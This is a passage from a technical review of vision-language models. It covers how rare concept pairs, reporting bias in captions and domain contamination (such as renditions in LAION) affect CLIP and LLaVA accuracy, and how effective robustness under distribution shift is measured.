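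Their formula divides by the number of different words and of possible pairs, instead of by the number of captions as above. Apart from some smoothing, which gives a value even to pairs that never share a caption, this shifts every PMI by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. Their published values are all well below zero, such as −17.9 for "breakfast" and "banana" and −23.0 for "muffin" and "rifle". The constant cancels out when we subtract one value from the other, and the difference of 5.1 means that, relative to chance, "breakfast" and "banana" share a caption roughly 160 times as often as "muffin" and "rifle" do.

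### Familiar objects in unfamiliar company

To test whether PMI affects accuracy, Qu and Xie chose 200,000 pairs across the PMI range, each combining an ImageNet class with another visible thing. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and the image generator Flux.1-dev turned the caption into a picture. They then used a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to identify the ImageNet class in each picture. The model was 14 points less accurate on the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. For example, it classified a rifle with a muffin on its stock as a "Dutch oven". Across four model sizes, the gap shrank only from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest.

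The correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy must be for averages over many pictures with similar PMI, because each individual answer is either right or wrong. For single pictures, a 14-point accuracy gap between the extremes of PMI corresponds to a correlation below 0.1. The gap is therefore more useful than the 0.97 figure. Like concept frequency, PMI predicts average accuracy much better than results on single pictures.

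Some of CLIP's errors on generated pictures may come from Flux.1-dev, which also learned from existing images and may draw rare combinations badly. The researchers' second test reduces this risk by using real ImageNet photographs, each with a small cut-out of another object pasted at a random spot and covering at most a tenth of the image. Accuracy was still up to 10 points lower when the pasted object had a low PMI with the main one, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.75. Clumsy editing is an unlikely explanation, because every cut-out looks somewhat out of place whatever its PMI. However, the two tests may measure different weaknesses, since fine-tuning CLIP on pasted images nearly eliminated the accuracy gap on such images but made little difference on the generated pictures.

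Two words can appear in the same caption without both objects appearing in the picture. Among the published examples, "chart" and "pot pie" have the highest PMI, at −16.3. Qu and Xie matched each class by the last word of its name, here "pie", so this value probably comes from captions about pie charts. They acknowledge that they had no human-labelled images to check how well words stand in for objects. Their tests with pasted objects show that an object's surroundings affect CLIP's answer. But they did not retrain a model with altered pairs, as Liang and colleagues did with clusters of similar images, so the link to how often the pair occurred in training remains a correlation.

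### Pairs in questions and answers

The same weakness appears in LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions using a CLIP encoder. Qu and Xie built a version whose encoder had trained on LAION-400M and tested it on two standard sets of questions about images, VQAv2, which is general, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in the image. For each question, they averaged the PMI of all word pairs in the question and its correct answer. For example, the question "Who is wearing glasses?" and the answer "woman" give the words "wear", "glasses" and "woman". The accuracy gap between the 5% of questions with the highest averages and the 5% with the lowest was 15 points on TextVQA, 15 on VQAv2's open questions and 4 on its yes-or-no questions.

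With OpenAI's encoder, the gaps were 10 points on TextVQA and 13 on VQAv2, even though the PMI values came from LAION-400M, on which that encoder never trained. Public counts therefore seem useful for pairs as well as single concepts when the training corpus is not public. These results are less conclusive about the cause than those from the edited photographs, because questions with unusual word pairs may be harder for other reasons, and the language model has also learned from text which words go together.

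LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the things in a question frequently co-occur in captions. Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" regardless of what the image shows. But their correlation of 0.77 covers only questions whose correct answer is "yes", and a model that is better at recognising common pairs would produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor should ask about common pairs in images where one of the two things is missing, since a biased model will still answer "yes".

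### What people don't write in captions

PMI can only be calculated for things that captions mention. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied four kinds of information that captions tend to omit: positions, numbers, negations, and what happened before or after the moment in the picture. They argue that the cause is reporting bias, people's habit of leaving out what a caption's reader would find obvious or uninteresting.

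They explain the habit with the maxims of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. People try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more, to assert only what they have evidence for, to stay relevant and to be clear. Someone with a photograph of two pets will write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" adds an unneeded detail and leaves open whose left is meant. "A group of cats" takes less effort than "six cats", and few readers care about the exact number. People also don't mention that a picture contains no parrots, or that a ball in the air will come down.

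To find out how rare such statements are, Kamath and colleagues searched the captions for a short list of keywords, then checked 100 matches by hand for each kind of information in each dataset. They counted a caption only if it expressed a position, number, negation or time relation visible in the image, which ruled out matches such as "Jeans under $25."

| | Keywords | LAION-2B, keyword found | LAION-2B, estimated real uses | COCO, real uses | LLaVA-1.5 data, real uses | Molmo data, real uses |
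|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | on top of, under, left of, right of | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| Counting | two to ten, 2 to 10 | 8.8% | 1.7% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 16.8% |
| Negation | not, n't | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Temporal | before, after | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

COCO's paid annotators were told not to describe the past or future in their captions. GPT-4 wrote part of LLaVA-1.5's data, and many of its statements about positions and numbers were wrong, such as "left of" for something on the right. Models trained on machine-written captions can therefore see words for position and number but learn to use them incorrectly.

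The shares for LAION-2B are rough, since each depends on 100 samples and a few keywords. The search left out "behind" and "on", which usually occurs in phrases such as "on sale". *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a count that found negation in at most 0.7% of pretraining captions, close to the 0.8% here before the hand check.

Even 0.1% of LAION-2B is over 2 million captions, which would be plenty for learning to recognise an object such as a yak. Kamath and colleagues argue that relations are harder to learn than objects or colours because the same relation can look very different from one image to the next. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, but a scene "before a game" looks nothing like one "before an exam". Captions also mention colours far more often than relations, and "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions.

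### Testing for the missing facts

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing tests to find out whether models had learned these things anyway. In each test, the model has to choose the right caption or answer for an image:

- Spatial: 412 images of two household objects, with one object on, under, to the left of or to the right of the other.
- Negation: 800 images of an object, with four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red". Three of the captions deny something true.
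- Counting: 507 images with between two and ten objects.
- Temporal: 200 images, each with one caption that places it before an event and one that places it after.

| | Spatial | Negation | Counting | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 50.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7% | 28.4% | 48.9% | 74.5% |
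| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 41.3% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3% | 56.1% | 85.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 22.2% | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 97.6% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0% | 49.0% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% | 42.0% | 92.3% | 83.5% |
| People (estimate) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The contrastive models do worse than chance on negation because they ignore the word "not". They match an image of a red chair to "a chair that is not red", since the caption contains "chair" and "red". They do much better on counting, in line with numbers being more common than negation in LAION's captions. But the counting images came from LAION, so the models may have seen them in training. Models can also miscount for other reasons, such as giving the usual number instead of the number shown.

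Differences within each test also fit the explanation. Both contrastive and generative models count small numbers of objects better than large ones, and people are more likely to write "two dogs" than "nine dogs". The models also handle "on" and "under" better than "left" and "right", which people tend to avoid in captions because the words are ambiguous.

The pattern is less consistent between LLaVA and Molmo. Molmo's data has more negations than LLaVA's, and Molmo does better on negation. But Molmo also scores 26 points higher on positions, although statements about positions make up less than half as large a share of its text as of LLaVA's. Kamath and colleagues note that Molmo also trained on the coordinates of objects in images, which their keyword search doesn't count. An audit of captions alone can miss training data that teaches the same fact in another form.

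The closed models in the table date from 2024 and have since been replaced by newer ones. Several had almost reached human accuracy on positions, and o1 had also come close on temporal relations. Negation remained the weak point, though o1 scored 42 points higher on it than GPT-4o. OpenAI published neither model's training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of that difference comes from better captions. o1 also works through a problem in text before it answers, which may help it handle negation without any change to its training images or captions.

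### More data of the same kind

If people everywhere leave out the same facts, collecting more of their captions should not help much. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP, of different sizes and trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-caption pairs. Errors on ImageNet fall steeply as models and datasets grow. In these tests, errors on spatial and temporal relations did not fall, and errors on negation fell very slightly, with the trend line staying at about 87%. Counting improved, but at that rate reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. They acknowledge that such trends can break at much larger scales.

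Newer measurements of the same models agree, and also show where scale helps. *CompoSET* (2026) compares a medium-sized CLIP model trained on LAION-400M with a much larger one trained on LAION-2B. On ColorSwap, a test in which two objects exchange colours, the larger model scores 32.0% and the smaller one 15.3%. On What'sUp, the source of the spatial test above, the larger model scores 0.5% and the smaller one 1.2%. Guessing would give 16.7% on both tests. Reporting bias would predict this difference, because captions often mention colours but hardly ever mention positions.

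The evidence on other languages is weaker. Kamath and colleagues tested a CLIP model whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages. It scored 4 points higher than the standard model on negation but lower on the other three tests, including 20 points lower on counting. They conclude from these results that speakers of all languages omit these facts. But captions without numbers might not improve counting, and they shouldn't make it so much worse. The two models came from different teams, so something other than the languages probably differed between them.

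### Captions or the training objective

An older explanation attributes the problem to contrastive training. In a batch of 32,768 pairs from LAION-2B, only about 33 captions would state a position. The position in "a cat left of a dog" matters only if the same batch also has a picture of a cat to the right of a dog. Otherwise, the words "cat" and "dog" are enough to find the matching image.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, shuffled the words of all the captions in two standard retrieval tests, and most models still found the right images almost as often as before. Cutting the images into pieces and rearranging them also made little difference. Contrastive training is itself a retrieval task, so a model can do well at it while treating a caption as an unordered set of words. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in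 *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, supported this with a proof that a text encoder can reach the best possible contrastive score without distinguishing a caption from a version with two concepts swapped. The proof doesn't establish how often real training produces such an encoder.

The best evidence against the contrastive objective comes from a comparison that changes only the training method. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a contrastive model and a captioning model on the same billion English pairs from WebLI, with nearly the same amount of computation. The captioning model learned to write each caption word by word, so every word affected its training. They then tested both models on SugarCrepe, where a model must choose between a true caption and a slightly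 altered one. When the altered caption swapped two parts of the true one, the captioning model was right 84.0% of the time and the contrastive model 63.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The captions must therefore have contained enough information to learn what belongs to what, and contrastive training made poor use of it.

A captioning model learns what sentences usually sound like, which gives it an advantage unrelated to images. On ARO, a test introduced by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a version that never saw any image scored between 83.7% and 98.8%, because the altered captions often read oddly. SugarCrepe is designed to avoid this fault, and Tschannen and colleagues note that a model without images does no better than chance on it. However, SugarCrepe's altered captions only replace, swap or add things, so the result is little evidence of how well a model handles negation or counting.

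Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, replied with the opposite experiment, keeping the contrastive objective and changing the data. Their images show handwritten digits that vary in colour, size, rotation and three other attributes, and the captions list some of these. In the realistic version, they matched the data to 100 web images they had annotated by hand. Over 90% of those images had an object that stood out, and captions concentrate on such objects. In the ideal version, every image shows two digits, neither of which stands out, and every caption describes both, with an average of 3.5 attributes each. They then tested whether the model could tell the correct caption from one that swapped an attribute between the two digits.

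| Training | Colour | Size | Rotation | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic data | 50.5% | 54.5% | 50.9% | 50.1% |
| Realistic data, larger model and batch | 54.7% | 65.5% | 74.0% | 55.4% |
| Realistic data with swapped captions as wrong answers | 77.1% | 75.7% | 74.8% | 62.4% |
| Ideal data | 94.7% | 91.3% | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| Ideal data, larger model and batch | 100.0% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

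Guessing gives 50% accuracy. With realistic data, the small model learned almost nothing about which attribute belonged to which digit. With the same objective and ideal data, it learned nearly everything in the table, but accuracy on two attributes not shown there, gaps and swellings in the digit, stayed below 70% until the model and batch were larger. Accuracy fell again when captions listed more than 3.5 attributes per digit, probably because the model can tell long lists of attributes apart without knowing which digit each attribute belongs to.

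The two experiments are compatible. Contrastive training teaches a model a relation only when the relation is needed to tell captions apart. Web captions seldom require this, so changing either the objective or the data helps. It is uncertain how well the digits represent web images, because the digit captions use a vocabulary of only 33 words and symbols. Kamath and colleagues concede part of the rival explanation in their appendix. Captions that do mention a position or a negation usually name the main objects first, and contrastive training can then succeed without the rest. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* describes a similar problem with long captions, which tend to open with a one-sentence summary. Models trained on them learn more from that sentence than from the details that follow.

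*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) suggests that the design of contrastive models forces a trade-off between recognising concepts and recognising which of them belong together. But in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained contrastive models on artificial scenes and obtained both abilities, even for combinations absent from the training data, once that data covered enough other combinations. CLIP's image encoder may also capture a fact even when CLIP fails to match the image to the right caption. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), simple classifiers identified which attribute belonged to which object from the image vector alone, with about 90% accuracy for two objects and 60% for crowded scenes.

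The evidence that missing captions cause failures is stronger for negation and counting, because adding such captions improves performance. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on millions of captions with negations raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 28%. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on two sets of 26,000 examples. The model scored 54.4% on counting after training on the set in which 39% of examples involved counting, and 50.7% after training on the set in which 6.9% did. The effect is small, but so was the amount of training. People also include all four kinds of facts when asked, so commissioning captions is a possible remedy.

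Colour swaps remain difficult for contrastive models once a scene has more than two objects. *Auto-Comp* (2026) tested 20 such models, and the best reached 74% when two objects could have swapped colours but only 19% with three, where guessing gives 16.7%. But not all errors on complicated captions come from combining details. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) split long captions into short statements, such as "There is a dark brown sofa", and tested each separately. This removed only some of the models' errors. An auditor who finds that a model misreads "a brown sofa to the left of a white lamp" should first check whether it recognises the sofa, the lamp and their colours, because if it doesn't, captions about positions won't fix the error.

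## Measuring performance under distribution shift

An audit shows which subjects and combinations are scarce in a training set, but not how much worse a model does on them. To measure that, researchers test the model on images that differ from its training data in a known way, such as sketches instead of photographs. A low score on sketches is hard to interpret by itself, because the model may be weak on every kind of image, or sketches may be hard for every model. Researchers therefore usually compare the model's score on the unfamiliar images with the score expected from its accuracy on familiar ones.

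### Effective robustness

The procedure comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) and *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). Both papers score many models on a familiar test set and a shifted one, then plot the two accuracies against each other. The accuracies rise together, and models trained in the same way on the same data tend to fall along one line. For ordinary classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet therefore predicts accuracy on sketches fairly well.

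The line is straighter if one first transforms both accuracies, for example with the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

$$\text{logit}(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. The logit treats the first improvement as much larger. It also keeps the predictions between 0 and 100%. The fitted line has a slope $m$ and an intercept $c$, and it turns a familiar accuracy $a$ into an expected accuracy under shift:

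$$\beta(a)=\text{logit}^{-1}\big(m\,\text{logit}(a)+c\big)$$

Effective robustness is the distance between a model's actual accuracy under shift and this expectation:

$$\rho = a_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(a_{\text{familiar}})$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that $m=1$ and $c=-1.05$. The shift then divides the odds of a right answer by about 2.9. A model that gets 70% of the familiar images right has odds of 7 to 3, and the line predicts that it will get 45% of the shifted images right. If it actually gets 60%, its effective robustness is 15 percentage points. The same line predicts 26% for a model that gets 50% of the familiar images right, and 66% for one that gets 85%.

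A model can have high effective robustness and still perform poorly. A model that scores 50% on the familiar images and 40% on the shifted ones is 14 points above the line, but an ordinary classifier that scores 85% on the familiar images would still be more accurate on both. The measure is useful for diagnosis because it separates a general weakness from a weakness on one kind of image, but it doesn't explain why a model scores above the line.

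### CLIP's extra points

ImageNet has several companion test sets that share its classes but differ in how their images look. The table gives the accuracy on six tests for two contrastive models of the same size (ViT-B/32), one trained by OpenAI on its private data and one trained on LAION-400M.

| Test set | Images | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Photographs | 63.4% | 62.9% |
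| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by the same procedure | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles | 44.1% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because a standard classifier gets them wrong | 31.4% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 42.3% | 49.4% |

ImageNet-R has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the first row. The sketch scores show most clearly what impressed researchers in 2021. A classifier trained on ImageNet that gets 68% of the validation photographs right would be expected to recognise about 14% of the sketches. OpenAI's model is less accurate on the photographs but recognises 42% of the sketches, so its effective robustness on sketches is at least 28 points. Years of work on ImageNet classifiers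 had produced nothing similar, and it looked as if training on image-text pairs had solved the problem.

CLIP trained on far more images than those classifiers, learned from captions instead of labels, used a contrastive objective, and drew its images from all over the web. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) separated these possible explanations for its robustness by training models on the same data with different methods. Some models learned from images and captions, some from images alone with later fine-tuning, and some from labels. Models with the same training data had similar effective robustness, whatever their method or architecture. Dataset size, captions and the contrastive objective therefore played little part in CLIP's robustness, which had to come from which images the data contained.

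In the same year, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues combined training data from several web sources in *Quality Not Quantity*. The effective robustness of a model trained on a mixture fell between the values for models trained on each source separately. Adding a second source can therefore make a model less robust. For example, if one source gives 20 points of effective robustness on sketches and another gives 8, a model trained on both would have fewer than 20.

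Neither result shows which property of the data matters. A model trained on millions of varied photographs may learn what a violin looks like well enough to recognise a drawing of one, and it should then cope with other unfamiliar kinds of image too. Or the training data may contain many drawings of violins, in which case the model's score on sketches is little evidence of how it would perform on other kinds of image.

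### Removing the near-copies

The simplest form of familiarity is sample contamination, where the training data contains test images or near-copies of them. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for such copies by comparing a CLIP image encoder's embeddings of training and test images. They found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. But only 0.14% of ImageNet's validation photographs had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 2.67% in ImageNet's training set.

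A model trained on LAION-400M was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. It recognised 35% of sketches with no close match in the training data and up to 69% of those with a near-exact copy. But a sketch unlike anything on the web may be an odd drawing that any model would find hard, so the team had to remove the similar images from the training data and retrain to measure how much those images contributed.

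"Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?" started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images so that both datasets would have the same closest matches to the test images. For each test image, the study found the closest match in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that match. If the closest match for a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, for example, every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch was deleted. The remaining web data resembled the test images no more than ImageNet does.

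| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Without images close to any of the six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

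Removing the training images closest to the sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points. The model still scored about 31 points above the 14% predicted by the linear trend for ImageNet classifiers, so near-copies account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scale and diversity of its training data help CLIP learn features that generalize better.

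The deletion was narrow, though. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but left sketches of cats, cars and violins. The team pointed this out and left open whether a model can learn to recognise a sketch of a dog by combining sketches of cats with photographs of dogs. They did not try to remove all sketches, because it was unclear what counts as one. A photograph of a tattooed arm, for instance, also contains a drawing.

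### Removing the whole domain

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) studies domain contamination, which occurs when the training data contains images of the same kind as a test set that is meant to be unfamiliar. These images need not resemble any particular test image. If the test set consists of sketches, any sketch in the training data counts as contamination.

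They sorted images into three classes, mainly by texture. A natural image is a photograph, or a very realistic computer rendering, that preserves fine texture. A rendition is a sketch, painting or graphic with flat or simplified texture. Collages, photographs with large drawn elements and images that consist mainly of text were classed as "ambiguous". They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by hand, along with 1,000 from each of twelve test sets. They then trained domain classifiers, built on CLIP, on 13,000 of the LAION images and kept the other 6,000 for checking.

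For this purpose, a classifier that misses many photographs does little harm, while one that lets drawings through would spoil the experiment. The researchers therefore set the thresholds so that 98% of the images assigned to a class belonged there, according to one half of the check images. At that setting, the classifier found only 41% of the natural images. From LAION-200M they obtained two datasets:

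- LAION-Natural, with about 57 million natural images.
- LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions.

They set aside the rest, nearly two-thirds of LAION-200M. With ordinary thresholds, the classifiers labeled about 14% of LAION-200M as renditions, compared with 1.2% of ImageNet's training set, so CLIP was trained on far more renditions than an ImageNet classifier.

The test sets also contained images from the opposite domain, which made up at least 5% of ImageNet-R and of several parts of DomainNet, another collection of photographs, paintings and drawings. The team removed these images too, then trained a ViT-B/32 model from scratch on each of four datasets of equal size. Two were LAION-Natural with 13 or 16 million of its images replaced by renditions, and one was a random sample of LAION-200M. The accuracies are averages over the cleaned test sets.

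| Training data (57 million images each) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million images exchanged for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million images exchanged for renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions recognised fewer than half as many drawings and paintings as the model trained on a random sample. Some of that gap could be due to the ambiguous images, which LAION-Natural also lacks. The two exchanged datasets rule out this explanation because they contain only natural images and renditions. With them, 13 million renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. The renditions therefore probably didn't help by introducing objects that the model hadn't seen before, because that should have improved its accuracy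 on photographs as well.

A score of 17.8% is still far above chance, so a model does learn something about drawings from photographs, though it may learn less than the score suggests. On the other half of the check images, 95% of those the classifier accepted as natural were natural. If that rate holds for all of LAION-Natural, nearly 3 million of its images are not natural, and some of those may be renditions.

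The team describes the generalization of web-trained models as an illusion, which is fair for renditions but too broad for distribution shift in general. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2, which contain photographs, the model trained on LAION-Natural had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so drawings don't explain CLIP's advantage on those tests. The web may also contain many photographs like the ones in these tests, such as objects seen from odd angles, but they are hard to filter out. The images in ImageNet-A, for example, have little in common except that a classifier failed on them.

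The experiments also use far fewer images than the billions that many models train on. When the team repeated the comparison with datasets of 4 to 57 million images, accuracy on most rendition tests stayed at about 40% of the accuracy achieved with an equally large random sample. The team expects the same at larger scales. The ratio barely changed over a fourteenfold increase in dataset size, which supports this expectation, but LAION-2B is about 40 times as large as LAION-Natural.

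### Why the two results agree

The 2024 paper's measurements are compatible with those in the study of near-copies, although the paper presents its findings as a direct challenge to that study. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran the domain classifiers on the earlier study's most heavily pruned dataset and found that at least 6.4% of its images were renditions, compared with 7.9% of LAION-200M before pruning. Pruning had removed the renditions most like those in the test but left roughly 12 million of the 16 million.

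Together, the studies suggest that a model needs to have seen many drawings, but not drawings of the same thing in the same pose as the test images. The earlier conclusion that diversity produces generally better features has to change. For sketches and paintings, diversity helps largely because a diverse dataset includes sketches and paintings. This also makes Fang and colleagues' finding that the data determines robustness more precise.

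Diagnosing a failure therefore requires counting how often the training data includes the image style as well as the concept. A corpus may contain 100,000 photographs of yaks and no drawings of them, but a model trained on it could still recognise a drawn yak if the corpus has enough drawings of other animals. If a model fails on drawings of everything, its training data probably contains too few drawings.

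The mixing experiments give some idea of how many images such a model needs. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to a fixed number of natural images, models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. A few renditions also helped more than a much larger number of additional photographs. With the total size fixed, the best average over both domains required a large share of renditions, but the paper is inconsistent about how large. The range recommended in the text runs from one rendition for every three natural images to equal numbers, while the best range in a figure caption runs from equal numbers to three renditions for every natural image. Only equal numbers fit both. The average gives drawings and photographs the same weight, so a developer whose users mostly send photographs would want fewer drawings. The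 table above shows that even 13 million renditions among 57 million images were enough to match the random web sample on renditions.

### Choosing the shift, the baseline and the images

A model should be tested on the shift it will meet in use, which is often several shifts at once. A camera trap in a new place, for example, photographs an unfamiliar background and records some species far more often than others. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi et al., 2025) builds such combinations from datasets whose images are labelled for several attributes, such as hair colour and smiling in portraits. It considers three shifts: an attribute that correlates with the answer in training but not in the test, an attribute value that is rare in training, and an attribute value that is absent from training. The study compares 26 methods on 168 pairs of training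 and test data, which involved training more than 100,000 models.

Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. But when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones reduced performance little further. Training methods that helped with one shift tended to help with the others. The same doesn't hold for training data, since the model trained on LAION-Natural was as robust as usual to new kinds of photograph but not to drawings. Someone choosing between models with different training data should therefore test each expected shift separately and then in combination.

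Jeon and colleagues also tested CLIP, LLaVA and other multimodal models without further training. The models did well on simple datasets of geometric shapes but much worse on complex real-world images. They had never trained on these datasets, so the difference built into the training and test data didn't apply to them. Their low scores show that the tasks were hard, but not which shift was responsible.

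Synthetic shifts, such as added noise, are a poor substitute for natural ones when testing robustness. Taori and colleagues found that models robust to synthetic shifts were not necessarily robust to natural shifts. A drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that the test images come from a new domain. Every model loses some accuracy on ImageNet-V2, even though the dataset follows ImageNet's collection procedure.

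Effective robustness also depends on the baseline, which is usually a line fitted to classifiers trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's validation photographs match those classifiers' training data more closely than they match a web-trained model's. The line therefore predicts too low a score under shift for the web-trained model and overstates its effective robustness. In the 2023 study, adding ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M raised accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 68.7%, but accuracy on ImageNet-R rose only from 72.6% to 72.9%, and on ObjectNet it fell from 44.8% to 44.0%. The model's effective robustness fell on both tests, although its accuracy on each changed by less than one percentage point.

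A tester should therefore report the raw accuracies alongside the difference. If the candidates are all web-trained, a line fitted to other web-trained models is a better baseline than one fitted to ImageNet classifiers. Two or three models are too few to fit a line, so it is more informative to compare their accuracy on matched images, such as photographs and drawings of the same twenty animals. A tester who has the resources to train a model can follow the 2024 study and compare the candidate with a model trained on a random sample of the same size.

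Researchers can check a public corpus for contamination directly by searching it for near-copies of the test images and running a domain classifier on a random sample. If the corpus is private, they can run the same checks on LAION, but the results are only a rough guide, as the table of CLIP's scores shows. The models trained on OpenAI's data and on LAION-400M differ by less than a point on ImageNet and ObjectNet, but OpenAI's model is 7 points worse on sketches and 10 points better on ImageNet-A. OpenAI's data may have contained fewer sketches, though the scores alone can't confirm it.

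Recent photographs, like those in Let It Wag, rule out most near-copies but not domain contamination. Even a newly drawn sketch belongs to a familiar domain if the model trained on other sketches. Inspecting the test images also helps. The model trained on LAION-Natural scored 22.0% on the uncleaned rendition tests and 17.8% on the cleaned ones, because some of the supposed renditions were photographs.

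### Tests built for web-trained models

One way to address domain contamination is to test models on images of a kind that the web hardly contains. The benchmark *LAION-C* (2025) replaces older distortions such as blur and compression artefacts, which are common in web images, with six new types designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on datasets as large as LAION. These were difficult for many models of the time, including GPT-4o, yet the best models matched or outperformed the best human participants. Evidently, a model trained on web data can still cope with something new. But the distortions are artificial, so good results on them are weak evidence that a model will cope with a new camera or a new style of drawing.

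Generative models can face unfamiliar questions as well as unfamiliar images. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) collected more than 41,000 pairs of images and questions that don't quite fit together. Some questions can't be answered from the image because they ask about an absent object or something outside the frame, and the model should decline to answer. Others have a false premise or an unanswerable part, but the main question is still answerable, and the model should answer it. The score for answerable questions averages accuracy and reasoning quality, and the score for unanswerable ones averages the rate of correct refusals and the quality of the reasons given. Three language models judged the reasoning. In a sample of 2,000 responses, people agreed with 97% of the automatic judgements on refusals and 89% of those on reasoning.

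The table averages the published scores over three question formats and all types of mismatch.

| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 44.2 |
| o1 | 75.8 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1 | 14.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.4 | 40.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79.1 | 60.3 |

Among the 18 models that Zhu and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best on answerable questions and Gemma 4 26B on unanswerable ones. Both are open models. Newer versions have since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose low scores also call for some caution. A model that answers too readily should do badly on unanswerable questions but well on answerable ones, and these two did badly on both. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 81 on answerable yes-or-no questions but only 30 on open ones, half the score of a Qwen model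 with 2 billion parameters. It seems unlikely that Claude is worse than such a small model at recognizing what is in a picture, so the form of its answers or the test's scoring probably accounts for part of the difference.

A low score on MMOOC is also poor evidence of a gap in the web data. Fine-tuning the small Qwen model on examples of the desired behaviour raised its score for reasoned refusals from 14.5 to 27 and its accuracy on answerable questions from 76% to 90%, without training its encoder on billions of new images. The model mostly learned when to answer, though fine-tuning also lowered its score on a general test by 5 points. MMOOC measures whether a model notices that it lacks the information to answer, which matters to users but is a different problem from failing to recognise a sketch.

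### Shape without texture

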